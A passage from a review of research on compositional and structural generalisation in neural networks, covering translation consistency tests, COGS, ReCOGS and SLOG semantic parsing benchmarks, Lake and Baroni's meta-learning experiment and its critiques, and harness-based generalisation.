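In *The Paradox of the Compositionality of Natural Language*, Dankers, Bruni and Hupkes (2021) adapted the tests to English-to-Dutch translation. They trained Transformers from scratch on about 1 million, 9 million or 69 million sentence pairs. Because a sentence can have many correct translations, they again measured consistency for synonyms, using 20 pairs of British and American forms such as "doughnut" and "donut".

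| Test sentences | What had to match | 1 million | 9 million | 69 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | whole translation | 37% | 52% | 63% |
| Natural | translation of the synonym | 61% | 75% | 85% |
| Generated from templates | whole translation | 49% | 67% | 76% |
| Generated from templates | translation of the synonym | 67% | 82% | 93% |

Much of the inconsistency was in other parts of the sentence, which the networks translated differently when only a word's spelling changed. They sometimes mistranslated the synonyms too. In "The child admires the king that eats the doughnut", and in the version with "donut", they occasionally translated the snack as "ezel", Dutch for "donkey". Consistency rose with the amount of training data, which Dankers and colleagues find unfavourable because compositionality is supposed to help a learner that has few examples.

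An inconsistent translation can still be correct. In a related test, Dankers and colleagues changed one noun, or one of two sentences joined by "and", and checked whether the rest of the translation stayed the same. When they examined a sample of the inconsistent pairs by hand, 40% had an error in one translation that was not in the other, 38% were equally good rewordings, and 16% were different readings of an ambiguous sentence. The share of errors was 59% for the networks with the least training data and 27% for those with the most. A low consistency score therefore exaggerates how often a well-trained network makes mistakes, although Dankers and colleagues found nothing in their changes that explained the rewordings.

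They then tested 20 idioms that each occurred at least 200 times in the full training data. For "by heart", they counted a translation as literal if it contained "hart", the Dutch word for heart, because the proper translation is "uit het hoofd" ("from the head"). Early in training, the networks produced little more than common Dutch words. They then translated the idioms literally and later learned the idiomatic translations, much as the networks trained on PCFG SET had first applied the rule and then learned the exceptions. At the end of training, the networks trained on less data still translated idioms literally more often.

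When Dankers and colleagues put each idiom among ten random words, the networks translated nearly all the idioms literally. "Out of the blue", for example, became "uit het blauwe". The networks rarely made this mistake in ordinary sentences, so the idiomatic translation depended on the context. The networks were often too literal with idioms, but they also reacted to synonym changes that should not have mattered.

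### What models answer and what they represent

Large pretrained models need a different kind of test, because nobody can control which English word combinations they saw in training. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, used three datasets to test 12 models on adjective-noun phrases.

- AddOne is their test of substitutivity. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested. ("New record" is not a synonym of "record", so this is a looser notion than the one in PCFG SET.)
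- PLANE tests systematicity. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- COMPCOMB tests overgeneralisation with 45 sets of words. The model has to judge that "trenchcoat" is closer in meaning to "coat" than "turncoat" is.

The table gives accuracy for COMPCOMB and weighted F1 for the other two. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores for the two possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. "Tuned" means fine-tuned to follow instructions.

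| Model | AddOne | PLANE | COMPCOMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 77.97 | 36.70 | 66.67 |
| LLaMA-2 7B, tuned | 18.01 | 33.73 | 72.59 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 78.49 | 35.35 | 45.93 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 95.56 |
| CodeLlama 7B, tuned | 75.36 | 42.67 | 71.11 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 54.92 | 33.33 | 93.33 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 77.58 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, tuned | 20.87 | 34.57 | 73.34 |
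| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.62 | 38.14 | 71.11 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 78.49 | 33.33 | 77.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B, tuned | 29.61 | 33.33 | 73.33 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.76 | 36.84 | 45.19 |

Dhar and colleagues conclude that larger size and instruction tuning do not reliably improve performance, and often reduce it. But some models have identical scores, which suggests that they may be giving the same answer to every item. Five models score exactly 33.33 on PLANE, which is what a model would get by always giving the same answer if each answer were correct for half of the items. Three models from different families score exactly 78.49 on AddOne. If about 85% of its items had the same answer, a model that always gave that answer would score about 78, and one that always gave the other would score about 4. The fall from 77.97 to 18.01 after tuning may therefore be mostly a change in the model's default answer,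 not a loss of compositional ability.

Idiom tests have a similar problem. *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that models tend towards either the figurative or the literal meaning of an idiom when given no context. Models with a stronger figurative tendency were generally more accurate on figurative uses.

Dhar and colleagues also examined the models' internal representations. For AddOne and PLANE, they trained a simple classifier to predict the correct answer from the representations in every fifth layer. For COMPCOMB, they checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to the one for "trenchcoat" than to the one for "turncoat". The results were above chance in all the models and varied much less with size and tuning than the models' answers did. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the classifier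 learned from labelled examples while the models had to answer from a prompt. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show that a model uses this information when it answers.

Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing to study idioms in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*. This method changes part of a model's internal activity and measures the effect on its output. They found that early parts of the network retrieve the figurative meaning and suppress the literal one. A separate, more direct route favours the literal meaning, so both remain available to later layers. If the words before the idiom point to one of the meanings, the model uses that context from the first layer onwards.

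## Can a model handle grammatical structures it has not seen?

Researchers use the term "structural generalisation" in two senses. In the GenBench taxonomy, it concerns only grammatical form. In semantic parsing, the task of turning a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning, it means interpreting sentences with new structures, which falls under compositional generalisation in GenBench. A model may have one ability without the other. For example, it may know that "the cakes on the table" takes "are" rather than "is", but still misread "The cake on the table burned" as saying that the table burned.

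### Removing a construction from the training text

Ordinary English text contains almost every English construction, so experimenters who want to test a model on an unseen one have to remove it from the training data. They filter out every sentence with the construction, train a model from scratch on the rest, and test it with minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical sentences where only one is grammatical. The model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time.

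Hupkes and colleagues give *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) as an example of this method. The paper studies negative polarity items, words such as "any" that need a suitable environment. "Nobody ate any fruit" is fine, but "Somebody ate any fruit" is not. To a good approximation, English allows these words where a general statement implies a more specific one. If nobody ate fruit, then nobody ate apples, but somebody may have eaten fruit without eating apples. The experimenters removed an environment from a model's training text. The model should still handle that environment if it has learned the general condition, but not if it has only memorised which words go with "any".

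*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports experiments of this kind on a wide range of constructions. Removing a construction from the training text generally lowered accuracy on it only a little, for both Transformers and recurrent networks. The Transformers were better at predicting text, but the recurrent networks generalised equally well. The models can't have memorised constructions they never saw, so they must have used indirect evidence, meaning sentences that lack the construction but are informative about it.

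Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these sentences in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* They trained five small Transformers on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena, following four steps for each.

1. They estimated how much each training sentence contributed to the model's preference for the grammatical sentences. For this they used influence functions, which approximate the effect of giving one training example more weight.
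2. They set aside the sentences that contain the construction itself.
3. They took the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, as the indirect evidence.
4. They removed these sentences, trained a new model from scratch, and tested it on other minimal pairs.

For every phenomenon and every model, removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing the indirect evidence for a different phenomenon typically lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so the sentences were not just useful for grammar in general. They shared only slightly more vocabulary with the test pairs than random sentences did, but they met some of the filter's structural conditions 4.7 times as often. The models thus seem to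 learn a construction largely from others with a similar structure. However, most of the filters depend on parsed sentences, and any examples of the construction that a filter missed because of a parsing error would count as indirect evidence.

Some phenomena were hard for these models even with the full corpus. They were right on only 55% of the reconstruction pairs, such as "It's herself who Anna criticised" and "It's herself who criticised Anna". On questions with words like "ever" ("Has Anna ever left?" against "Anna has ever left"), they were right on 31%, which is worse than guessing. The models have only 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so larger ones may not have these difficulties.

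### Two rules that fit the same sentences

English speakers turn a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "will", to the front. If the statement has two auxiliaries, a hierarchical rule moves the one in the main clause, whereas a linear rule moves the one that comes first.

| Statement | Hierarchical rule | Linear rule |
|---|---|---|
| The boy will leave. | Will the boy leave? | Will the boy leave? |
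| The boy who can swim will leave. | Will the boy who can swim leave? | Can the boy who swim will leave? |

In experiments by McCoy and colleagues in 2018 and 2020, the training data fit both rules, and only the test items distinguished between them. A network that follows the linear rule is therefore still consistent with its training data. The test measures the network's inductive bias, its tendency to favour one rule when several fit the data equally well.

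The example comes from a debate about how children learn grammar. Children very rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet by about four and a half they consistently use the hierarchical one. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must be born with a bias towards hierarchical rules. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments with neural networks and reports mixed results. Networks trained to turn statements into questions, including McCoy and colleagues', failed unless their designers built in a bias towards structure. Training networks to predict text instead, training them for much longer, or adding information about meaning all helped, but most of the successes involved artificial data.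 Simple models based on short word sequences also did well on some items but failed on other types of sentence. Such a model can reject "Can the boy who swim will leave?" only because "who swim" is rare.

Yang and colleagues trained models on 10 to 100 million words, roughly the amount of language a child or young adolescent has heard, and controlled how much direct evidence the text contained. They used minimal pairs to test question formation and three other phenomena from the same debate. Transformers and recurrent networks scored above chance after 10 million words, but learned less efficiently than children as the amount of text grew. Built-in biases that improved the models' grammar in general did not consistently help with these phenomena. The results count against the claim that only innate grammar could make this generalisation possible. They don't contradict the earlier failures,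 because choosing between two complete questions is easier than producing the right one.

### Invented words

In a "wug" test, someone is asked for the plural of a noun invented for the test. They can't have memorised the plural, so the right answer is evidence of a rule. Experimenters can also choose the invented word to test a particular part of the rule. For example, the plural of "natch" needs an extra syllable ("natches"), and the past tense of "spling" could be the regular "splinged" or "splung", by analogy with "cling".

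Most research on inflection in neural networks has used random splits, as Hupkes and colleagues note, although newer studies also test generalisation across languages. A made-up test word may not be new to a large language model. "Wug", for example, appears on many web pages, often next to its plural.

### Known words in new roles and new structures in COGS

In COGS, Kim and Linzen's semantic parsing test, the logical form of "A cat smiled" is

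cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁)

Here x₁ is a cat, x₂ is an event of smiling, and x₁ is the agent (the one who smiles) of x₂. The subscripts are the positions of the words in the sentence, counting from zero. The training set has 24,155 examples, and the generalisation test has 1,000 examples of each of 21 types.

| What is new in the test | Types | Kind | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
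| Role of a known word | 9 | lexical | A hedgehog ate the cake. | The baby liked the hedgehog. |
| Pattern of a known verb | 6 | lexical | The crocodile blessed William. | A muffin was blessed. |
| Noun with another class of verb | 3 | lexical | A cobra helped a dog. | The cobra froze. |
| Role of a modified phrase | 1 | structural | Noah ate the cake on the plate. | The cake on the table burned. |
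| Depth of nesting | 2 | structural | Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced. | Emma said that Noah knew that Lucas saw that the cat danced. |

In the lexical types, the model has seen the sentence structure in training, but not with the word being tested. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates. The structural types require the model to combine familiar structures into a new one.

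For *COGS*, Kim and Linzen (2020) trained a Transformer and two recurrent networks from scratch. All three scored between 96% and 99% on the in-distribution test. On the generalisation test, the Transformer averaged 35% and the recurrent networks 32% and 16%. Almost all the correct answers on this test were for lexical types. The models scored zero or nearly zero on the structural types, where the few correct answers were for prepositional phrases nested three deep, one level more than in training. Training on 100 examples of each key word instead of one improved the models' scores on lexical types, but this remedy doesn't apply to the structural types.

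Later models raised the average mainly through the lexical types. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) lists a score of 83% for T5, a pretrained Transformer. T5 got 97% of the lexical items right, but none of the items with modified subjects or deeper "that" clauses, and only 9% of those with deeper prepositional phrases. Since 18 of the 21 types are lexical, a model can reach 86% without any structural generalisation. Fu and Liu report scores below that, 81% to 84%, for fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models.

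### How much of the failure comes from the notation

The same meaning can be written in many notations, and Wu and colleagues suspected that the one COGS uses made the test needlessly hard. Each variable in COGS is three tokens: "x", an underscore and a number. When they deleted the "x" and the underscore, a Transformer's accuracy on one lexical type, a person's name in a new role, rose from 74% to 92%. In the original notation, "x" followed a comma about 45,000 times in the training data, while "Emma", the most common name, followed one only about 4,300 times. The Transformer was therefore probably biased towards writing "x" where a name belonged.

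The notation also affects the structural types. More deeply nested sentences are longer, so their logical forms contain numbers higher than any in training, and the network has no trained vectors for them. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples into longer ones without deepening the nesting. Accuracy on deeper nesting then rose far above the best published scores.

Modified subjects pose a similar problem. In the training data, a modified noun always comes after the verb, so its variable has a fairly high number, but in "The cake on the table burned" the cake is x₁. Wu and colleagues tried several changes to the training data and measured exact-match accuracy on modified subjects.

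| Change to the training data | Recurrent network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Some modified objects moved to the front | 8.1% | 18.6% |
| The same, plus filler words ("um") | 8.7% | 20.5% |
| Phrases such as "a leaf painting the spaceship", with their own symbol | 54.9% | 24.7% |
| The same phrases, with the symbol for prepositional phrases | 88.7% | 82.7% |

Wu and colleagues attribute the original failure mostly to the way COGS numbers its variables. The table only partly supports this. Moving an object to the front, as in "The cake on the plate Noah ate", changes the numbers without putting a modifier on a subject, and accuracy stayed below 21%. The largest gains came from training sentences such as "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". These sentences also show that subjects can have modifiers, which may explain some of the improvement. Wu and colleagues also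 question whether the original test is fair, since a learner who has met modifiers only on objects could reasonably conclude that subjects don't take them.

The revised dataset, ReCOGS, includes the shorter variables, the longer examples and the moved objects. Its variables are numbered randomly, and a logical form counts as correct even if its parts are in a different order or its variables have different names. On modified subjects, the recurrent network scored 13.4% and the Transformer 4.5%. The original notation may explain why earlier scores were exactly zero, but the task remains difficult with the revised one.

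### SLOG and the effect of distance

*SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) extends COGS to 17 structural types. The 14 new types include relative clauses, questions and centre embedding, in which a clause sits in the middle of another, as in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased held". *SLOG* also adds standalone phrases such as "the cat on the table" to the training set, so that modified nouns no longer occur only after a verb. Its scoring ignores variable names and the order of the parts.

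The training set contains sentences nested up to two levels deep and four levels deep, but not three, so that the effect of depth can be separated from that of length. The test covers three levels and five to twelve. Sentences with three levels do not require a model to extrapolate to greater length, yet a Transformer trained from scratch got none of the centre-embedded ones right. T5 scored 64% and LLaMA, a pretrained language model from 2023, scored 51%.

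With five or more levels of nesting, all three Transformers failed completely when the correct output was longer than any in training. When its length was within the range seen in training, LLaMA scored 46% on prepositional phrases, 40% on "that" clauses and 0% on centre embedding. These results qualify Wu and colleagues' conclusion that models struggle with nesting largely because of length. Their experiments did not include centre embedding, which was the hardest kind of nesting for the Transformers in SLOG.

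Li and colleagues also compared sentences with a prepositional phrase in different positions. In training, such phrases had modified only direct objects or standalone nouns.

| Test sentence | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fish was given to a cat on the mat. | 95.5% | 97.5% | 98.2% |
| Emma gave a fish to a cat on the mat. | 22.9% | 50.5% | 75.5% |
| Emma gave a cat on the mat a fish. | 4.5% | 9.7% | 36.3% |
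| A cat on a mat ate a fish. | 0.0% | 0.8% | 28.9% |

The models did worst when "the mat" or "a mat" stood between the verb and one of its nouns. In "A cat on the mat froze", they often identified the mat as what froze. Distance can't be the only cause, because scores also differ widely between the two easier sentences, where the modified noun comes at the end.

### Which structures remain hard

The AM-Parser was the strongest system in the original SLOG experiments, scoring 70.8% overall, compared with 40.6% for T5 and 40.1% for LLaMA. It uses a neural network to assign a type to each word and hand-written rules to combine the types. Two systems from 2026 follow the same plan. *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (Wei, 2026) replaces the combination rules with a small network that learns them. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026)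 returns to hand-written rules but uses types that specify whether a word's partner is to its left or right.

| Structure | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Learned rules | Directional rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That" clauses, 5–12 levels | 5.3% | 12.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| Centre embedding, 5–12 levels | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0.8% | 28.9% | 57.6% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
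| Relative clause on the subject | 0.2% | 29.5% | 55.8% | 4.7% | 52.0% |
| "What did Emma give to the cat?" | 98.5% | 8.6% | 29.4% | 0.0% | 99.6% |
| "What did Emma say that the cat found?" | 24.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 84.7% |
| All 17 types | 40.6% | 40.1% | 70.8% | 67.3% | 90.7% |

Relative clauses on the subject, as in "The cat that froze smiled", are the clearest remaining difficulty, since no system in the table gets much more than half of them right. The directional system also scores low on deeply nested "that" clauses, but this score varied greatly between training runs. Its high overall score depends partly on using a larger pretrained network to process the sentence. With the same pretrained network as the AM-Parser, it scored 75.9%.

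An intermediate score can result from complete success on some structures and complete failure on others. The system with learned rules got 41.4% of questions with modified nouns right. Wei divided these questions into ten patterns, and the system got every item right in six and every item wrong in the other four. It could interpret "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", but not active questions about an object, such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?". The cause must be more specific than a lack of any questions in the training data, which is Wei's explanation, because Li and colleagues describe a training set with both relative clauses and simple questions, including "What did Emma see?".

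These systems also have an advantage over language models, because Wei designed their word types to cover every structure in SLOG, including those in the test. The T5 and LLaMA scores are from 2023, and current models may do much better.

Training an ordinary Transformer on syntax can help it somewhat with unseen structures. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) reports that two versions of its method beat T5 by 8 and 14 points on centre embedding at least five levels deep.

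Rare structures cause errors in more natural sentences too. *Evaluating CxG Generalisation in LLMs via Construction-Based NLI Fine Tuning* (2025) tested whether fine-tuned models could judge what can be inferred from sentences with particular constructions. The models tended to interpret creative examples of a less common construction, such as the depictive ("She ate the fish raw"), as if they had the meaning of a more common one.

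## Does passing a compositional test show that a model has learned the rules?

Linguists distinguish competence, which is what a speaker knows, from performance, which is what the speaker does on a particular occasion. Someone who knows how to multiply may still get 47 × 86 wrong in their head, while someone who doesn't can get it right by having memorised the answer. A model's test score measures its performance, but whether it has learned the rules is a question about its competence.

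Most of the recent argument concerns one experiment. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), Lake and Baroni trained a small Transformer on thousands of invented languages and compared it with people. They concluded that the model meets Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge to neural networks.

### Practice on many small grammars

Lake and Baroni tested people with a language in which four words name colours and three are functions. The output is a row of coloured circles.

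| Word | What it does | Example | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| dax, wif, lug, zup | names a colour | dax | RED |
| fep | repeats the colour before it three times | dax fep | RED RED RED |
| blicket | puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it | wif blicket dax | GREEN RED GREEN |
| kiki | swaps what comes before it with what comes after it | dax kiki lug | BLUE RED |

The functions can combine. "Wif blicket dax kiki lug" gives BLUE GREEN RED GREEN, because "kiki" puts the result of "wif blicket dax" after the blue circle. Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" appears only on its own in the examples.

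Lake and Baroni call their training method meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), because the network practises learning new languages instead of learning one.

1. A program generates a random grammar with four colour words and three functions.
2. From this grammar it produces up to 14 study examples, with their outputs, and 10 queries.
3. The network receives a query and all the study examples as one input, and writes an output.
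4. The training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the target output more probable. The network also practises reproducing the outputs of the study examples.
5. The next episode uses another grammar, in which the same words have different meanings.

The network trained on 100,000 such episodes, going through them 50 times. It then had to answer queries in a grammar it had never seen, with its parameters fixed. Memorising the meaning of "dax" would not help, so the network had to work it out from the examples, as with in-context learning.

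The 25 human participants saw the same kind of examples, which stayed on the screen while they answered.

| Measure | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that were exactly right | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| The same, for outputs longer than any in the study examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Share of errors that turned each word into one circle | 24.4% | 56.3% |

The match in the first row is partly by design. Lake and Baroni replaced the correct output with a typical human mistake in a fifth of the training cases, a share they chose to approximate human accuracy. Their most systematic network provides better evidence of ability, because it got every query right when it gave its most probable answer instead of sampling one at random from its predictions. The same architecture trained only on the 14 study examples got none right in any of ten runs.

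MLC also did well on parts of two older tests, SCAN and COGS. Lake and Baroni shuffled the meanings of words between episodes, so that "jump" might mean WALK in one and LOOK in the next. The network's error rate was 0.22% on SCAN's "jump" split, compared with 99.27% for an ordinarily trained Transformer, and 0.87% on the lexical types in COGS, compared with 6.08%. But it got everything wrong on SCAN's length split and on the three structural types in COGS.

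*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that, after meta-learning, a network could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when related trials came in blocks than when they were mixed.

Lake and Baroni say their method succeeds when a new episode is in-distribution relative to the training episodes, even if its queries are out of distribution relative to its study examples. They don't expect it to work for episodes unlike those in training.

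### Three levels of evidence

In *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues repeated the experiment and distinguished three increasingly strong levels of evidence.

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes from the generator that produced the training episodes.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing one property of the grammar or query at a time and checking whether the model still applies the rules.
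- Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the model's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the outputs. Willkomm and colleagues did not attempt this.

Their Transformer scored 95.2% on the queries from Lake and Baroni's 200 validation grammars. Apart from which word has which meaning, these grammars contain little that is new. In 178 of them, the three function forms also occur together in training. Another 21 combine familiar forms in a new way, and only one contains a form missing from training. The benchmark therefore mostly measures whether the network can fit new words into familiar patterns.

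For behavioural evidence, Willkomm and colleagues generated their own episodes.

| Test | Accuracy | Within the limits of the training episodes? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of two tokens | 98.4% | yes |
| Inputs of eight tokens | 64.5% | yes |
| Inputs of nine tokens | 16.3% | no |
| A function that outputs its argument just once | 0% | no |
| Two familiar functions in alternation | 0% | yes |

Small independent errors can't explain the fall in accuracy between two and eight tokens. If the error rate per input token had stayed the same, accuracy at eight tokens would have been about 94% (0.984⁴). The network could still reproduce at least 99% of its study examples.

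The function in the fourth row leaves a colour unchanged, which is simpler than any function in training. But every training function had produced at least two circles from single colours, and the network had apparently learned that all functions do this. In contrast, it scored 95% on functions that paired a familiar input pattern with a familiar output pattern for the first time.

The last row is the most informative. Suppose f swaps its two arguments and g keeps them in order. When f takes precedence, the correct output for "a f b g c f d" is D B C A, because g keeps B and C in order. The network had seen examples of both functions and of their combination in pairs, and it could reproduce them all. Yet it got no queries like this one right, and about 80% of its outputs were what f alone would have produced (D C B A in this example). When Willkomm and colleagues asked for the inner part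 of a query and the final step separately, the network got both right 98.8% of the time.

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, independently found similar problems. They tested a network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct outputs, so its errors can't come from imitating human mistakes. They generated 100 new queries in the grammar from the human experiment and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under only some and 25 under none.

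For one query pattern, accuracy also depended on which colour the word that the examples showed only on its own stood for. It was 62% when the word meant green and 16% when it meant yellow. A learner that had worked out the rule would have no reason to treat the colours differently. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new network on examples that included no functions with outputs of length four. It could not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included shorter and longer repetitions.

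Even within the original benchmark, a network can do poorly on some grammars in ways the average doesn't show. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) reran one of the released networks on the validation grammars in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, an earlier paper from the same group as Willkomm's. The network scored 41% on the worst grammar, where it confused a word meaning "twice" with one meaning "thrice".

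### Do the failures refute Lake and Baroni?

Lake and Baroni predicted some of these failures. They had said that the network would not handle forms it had not practised, so the results for nine-token inputs and single-output functions add detail to a known limit.

Willkomm and colleagues argue that the decline between two and eight tokens is different, because inputs of all these lengths occur in training. But about 69% of the training queries had two to four tokens, so a test of only eight-token inputs has a different distribution from the training data, even though each input is within the range of lengths seen in training. Lake and Baroni wrote "in-distribution", which could mean either that the test lengths fall within the training range or that they follow the training distribution.

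The network's trouble with alternating functions is harder to excuse as a limit on performance. The network does have to carry out several steps without writing down the intermediate result, like a person doing mental arithmetic, but it answered queries of the same length perfectly when f occurred three times. It had trouble switching between functions, which someone who had learned both rules should be able to do.

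The criticisms do not refute Lake and Baroni's narrower claim that practice can bring a standard network to human accuracy on a test it otherwise fails completely. But the evidence is against the stronger interpretation, that the network infers the rules of a new grammar and applies them wherever they fit. It is unknown whether the network is "human-like" on the new tests, because none of the critics gave these tests to people. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and this seems very likely for the fourfold repetition.

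Researchers also disagree about what would answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, who wanted an explanation of systematicity and not just an example of it. Goodale and Mascarenhas hold to this standard. Even a perfect score would not meet it, since a mind with a small enough language could get one from a stored list of sentences. Woydt and colleagues set a more testable standard, which MLC has not yet met. They argue that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would.

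### Tests that leave out part of the problem

The tests themselves may also ask too little. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, object that a SCAN command such as "jump twice and walk" already states which actions to take and in what order. The model has to interpret a solution, not find one. The actions also hardly affect each other, so the model needn't learn how their effects interact. (MLC does make the network infer what words mean, but its queries still specify which functions to apply.)

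In their alternative, TranSGrid, the model gets two 6 × 6 boards of digits and must give a series of actions that turns one into the other. The ten kinds of action include shifting a row, swapping two columns and rotating a 2 × 2 block. Any series that produces the target board counts as correct. The test contains many combinations of three to five actions whose effects largely cancel out, so only a few digits end up in new places and comparing the boards reveals little about which actions were used.

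Qi and colleagues trained seven Transformers from scratch on 30 million examples with up to nine actions. The table gives the results for the largest, which has 88 million parameters. In a second column, a problem counts as solved if any of the model's eight most probable answers works.

| Test | One answer | Any of eight answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out test | 79.6% | 80.2% |
| TranSGrid, all problems | 55.3% | 61.6% |
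| TranSGrid, 5–8 actions | 54.3% | 65.2% |
| TranSGrid, 9–12 actions (hardest part) | 15.8% | 21.3% |
| Variant with actions on separate parts of the board | 78.4% | 79.9% |
| Variant with all but the last action given | 65.3% | 78.4% |

Most problems in the hardest part had more actions than any in training, so the 15.8% score there reflects the model's handling of length as well as recombination. The problems with 5 to 8 actions are better evidence about recombination, because training included problems of that length and the model still failed on almost half.

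In the last two rows, Qi and colleagues put the simplifications back. Keeping the actions apart restored accuracy to about the level of the ordinary test. They say that giving the model all but one action of the solution did the same, but this is true only if the model may try eight answers. With one answer, it reached 65.3%.

TranSGrid shows that a good score on a random split can hide difficulty with interacting actions. It is less clear that the failures show a lack of systematicity, because finding a solution requires search as well as knowledge of the rules, and a model could fail for lack of either. Similarly, someone who can predict the result of any series of moves on a Rubik's cube may still be unable to solve it.

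### Looking inside the network

If a model's behaviour can't settle what it has learned, its internal computations might. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026) trained a smaller Transformer on a simplified version of the MLC task and traced how it produced its answers. The model reached 94% on new episodes. Suppose B means blue, D means pink and A means red, and a study example shows that "B S D" gives pink blue pink. The model then has to work out what "A S B" gives.

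1. The network links each colour in the example's output to the position of its word. Pink belongs to the third word and blue to the first, so the pattern is 3, 1, 3.
2. It links the words in the question to their positions. Red is now in position 1 and blue in position 3.
3. It follows the pattern 3, 1, 3 with the new colours and writes blue red blue.

Tang and colleagues confirmed the account by disabling the parts of the network involved, which destroyed the position information, and by editing the network's internal activity, which changed the output in predictable ways. In this task a function is only an order of positions, so following the positions for any pair of words is a real rule with variables, although Tang and colleagues describe the network as working without any representation of what S means. Each simplified question contains only one function, so the circuit does not explain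 how a network could combine several. It explains how the network can fit new words into a demonstrated pattern, which is the ability Willkomm and colleagues also found, but this falls short of the complete grammar that their third level requires.

An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, propose a numerical measure instead. In mathematics, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way things combine. If a network composes meanings, its representation of "jump twice" should be predictable from its representations of "jump" and "twice". Their homomorphism error is

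HE = E[ d( Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂) ) ]

Here Φ(e) is the network's internal vector for the expression e, and ∘ combines two expressions. The operation ⋆ is a small function trained to predict the vector for the combined expression from the vectors for its parts. The distance between the predicted and actual vectors is d, and E is the average over many pairs.

An and Du trained tiny Transformers on a task like SCAN and added meaningless words to the training inputs. As they added more of these words, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose and accuracy on longer, unseen commands fell. A curve fitted to the results accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. Penalising the error during training improved accuracy (p = 0.023).

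The evidence is weaker than it looks. Accuracy fell only from about 47% to 42%, so there was little variation to explain. More seriously, the vector for "jump twice" was the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice". During training with the penalty, the prediction function received both vectors, so it could reduce the error to zero by averaging them, even if the network composed nothing. A convincing version of the measure would need a representation of the whole phrase that isn't defined by the vectors for its parts.

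### When software does the combining

People usually run current models inside a harness, a program that controls what text the model receives and carries out the model's actions. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, study harnesses that keep a long text outside the model. In their Recursive Language Model, the model writes code that splits the text into pieces, sends each piece to a new language model call, and combines the answers. For example, to count the questions of a certain type in a long list, the model can write a loop that sends out short batches for labelling and adds up the results. The same loop works for a list eight times as long.

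One study used reinforcement learning to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short versions of six tasks, with and without harnesses, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The model alone often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. With the recursive harness, the gains on short tasks largely carried over to the long ones. A simpler harness without extra model calls also generalised well where a short program could solve the whole task, but it struggled when each piece of text needed reading. Some strategies also carried over to new subjects. For example, after training on finding texts with a similar writing style, the system got better at finding analogous mathematics problems.

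Whether this counts as compositional generalisation depends on why one is asking. A developer who needs long documents processed correctly can treat the model and harness as one system, and that system does generalise. A researcher asking what a neural network can learn would credit the network only with learning to write a suitable program and recognising when to use it again. The loop itself is an explicit symbolic program that works at any length, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly cite it in support of the Classical view.

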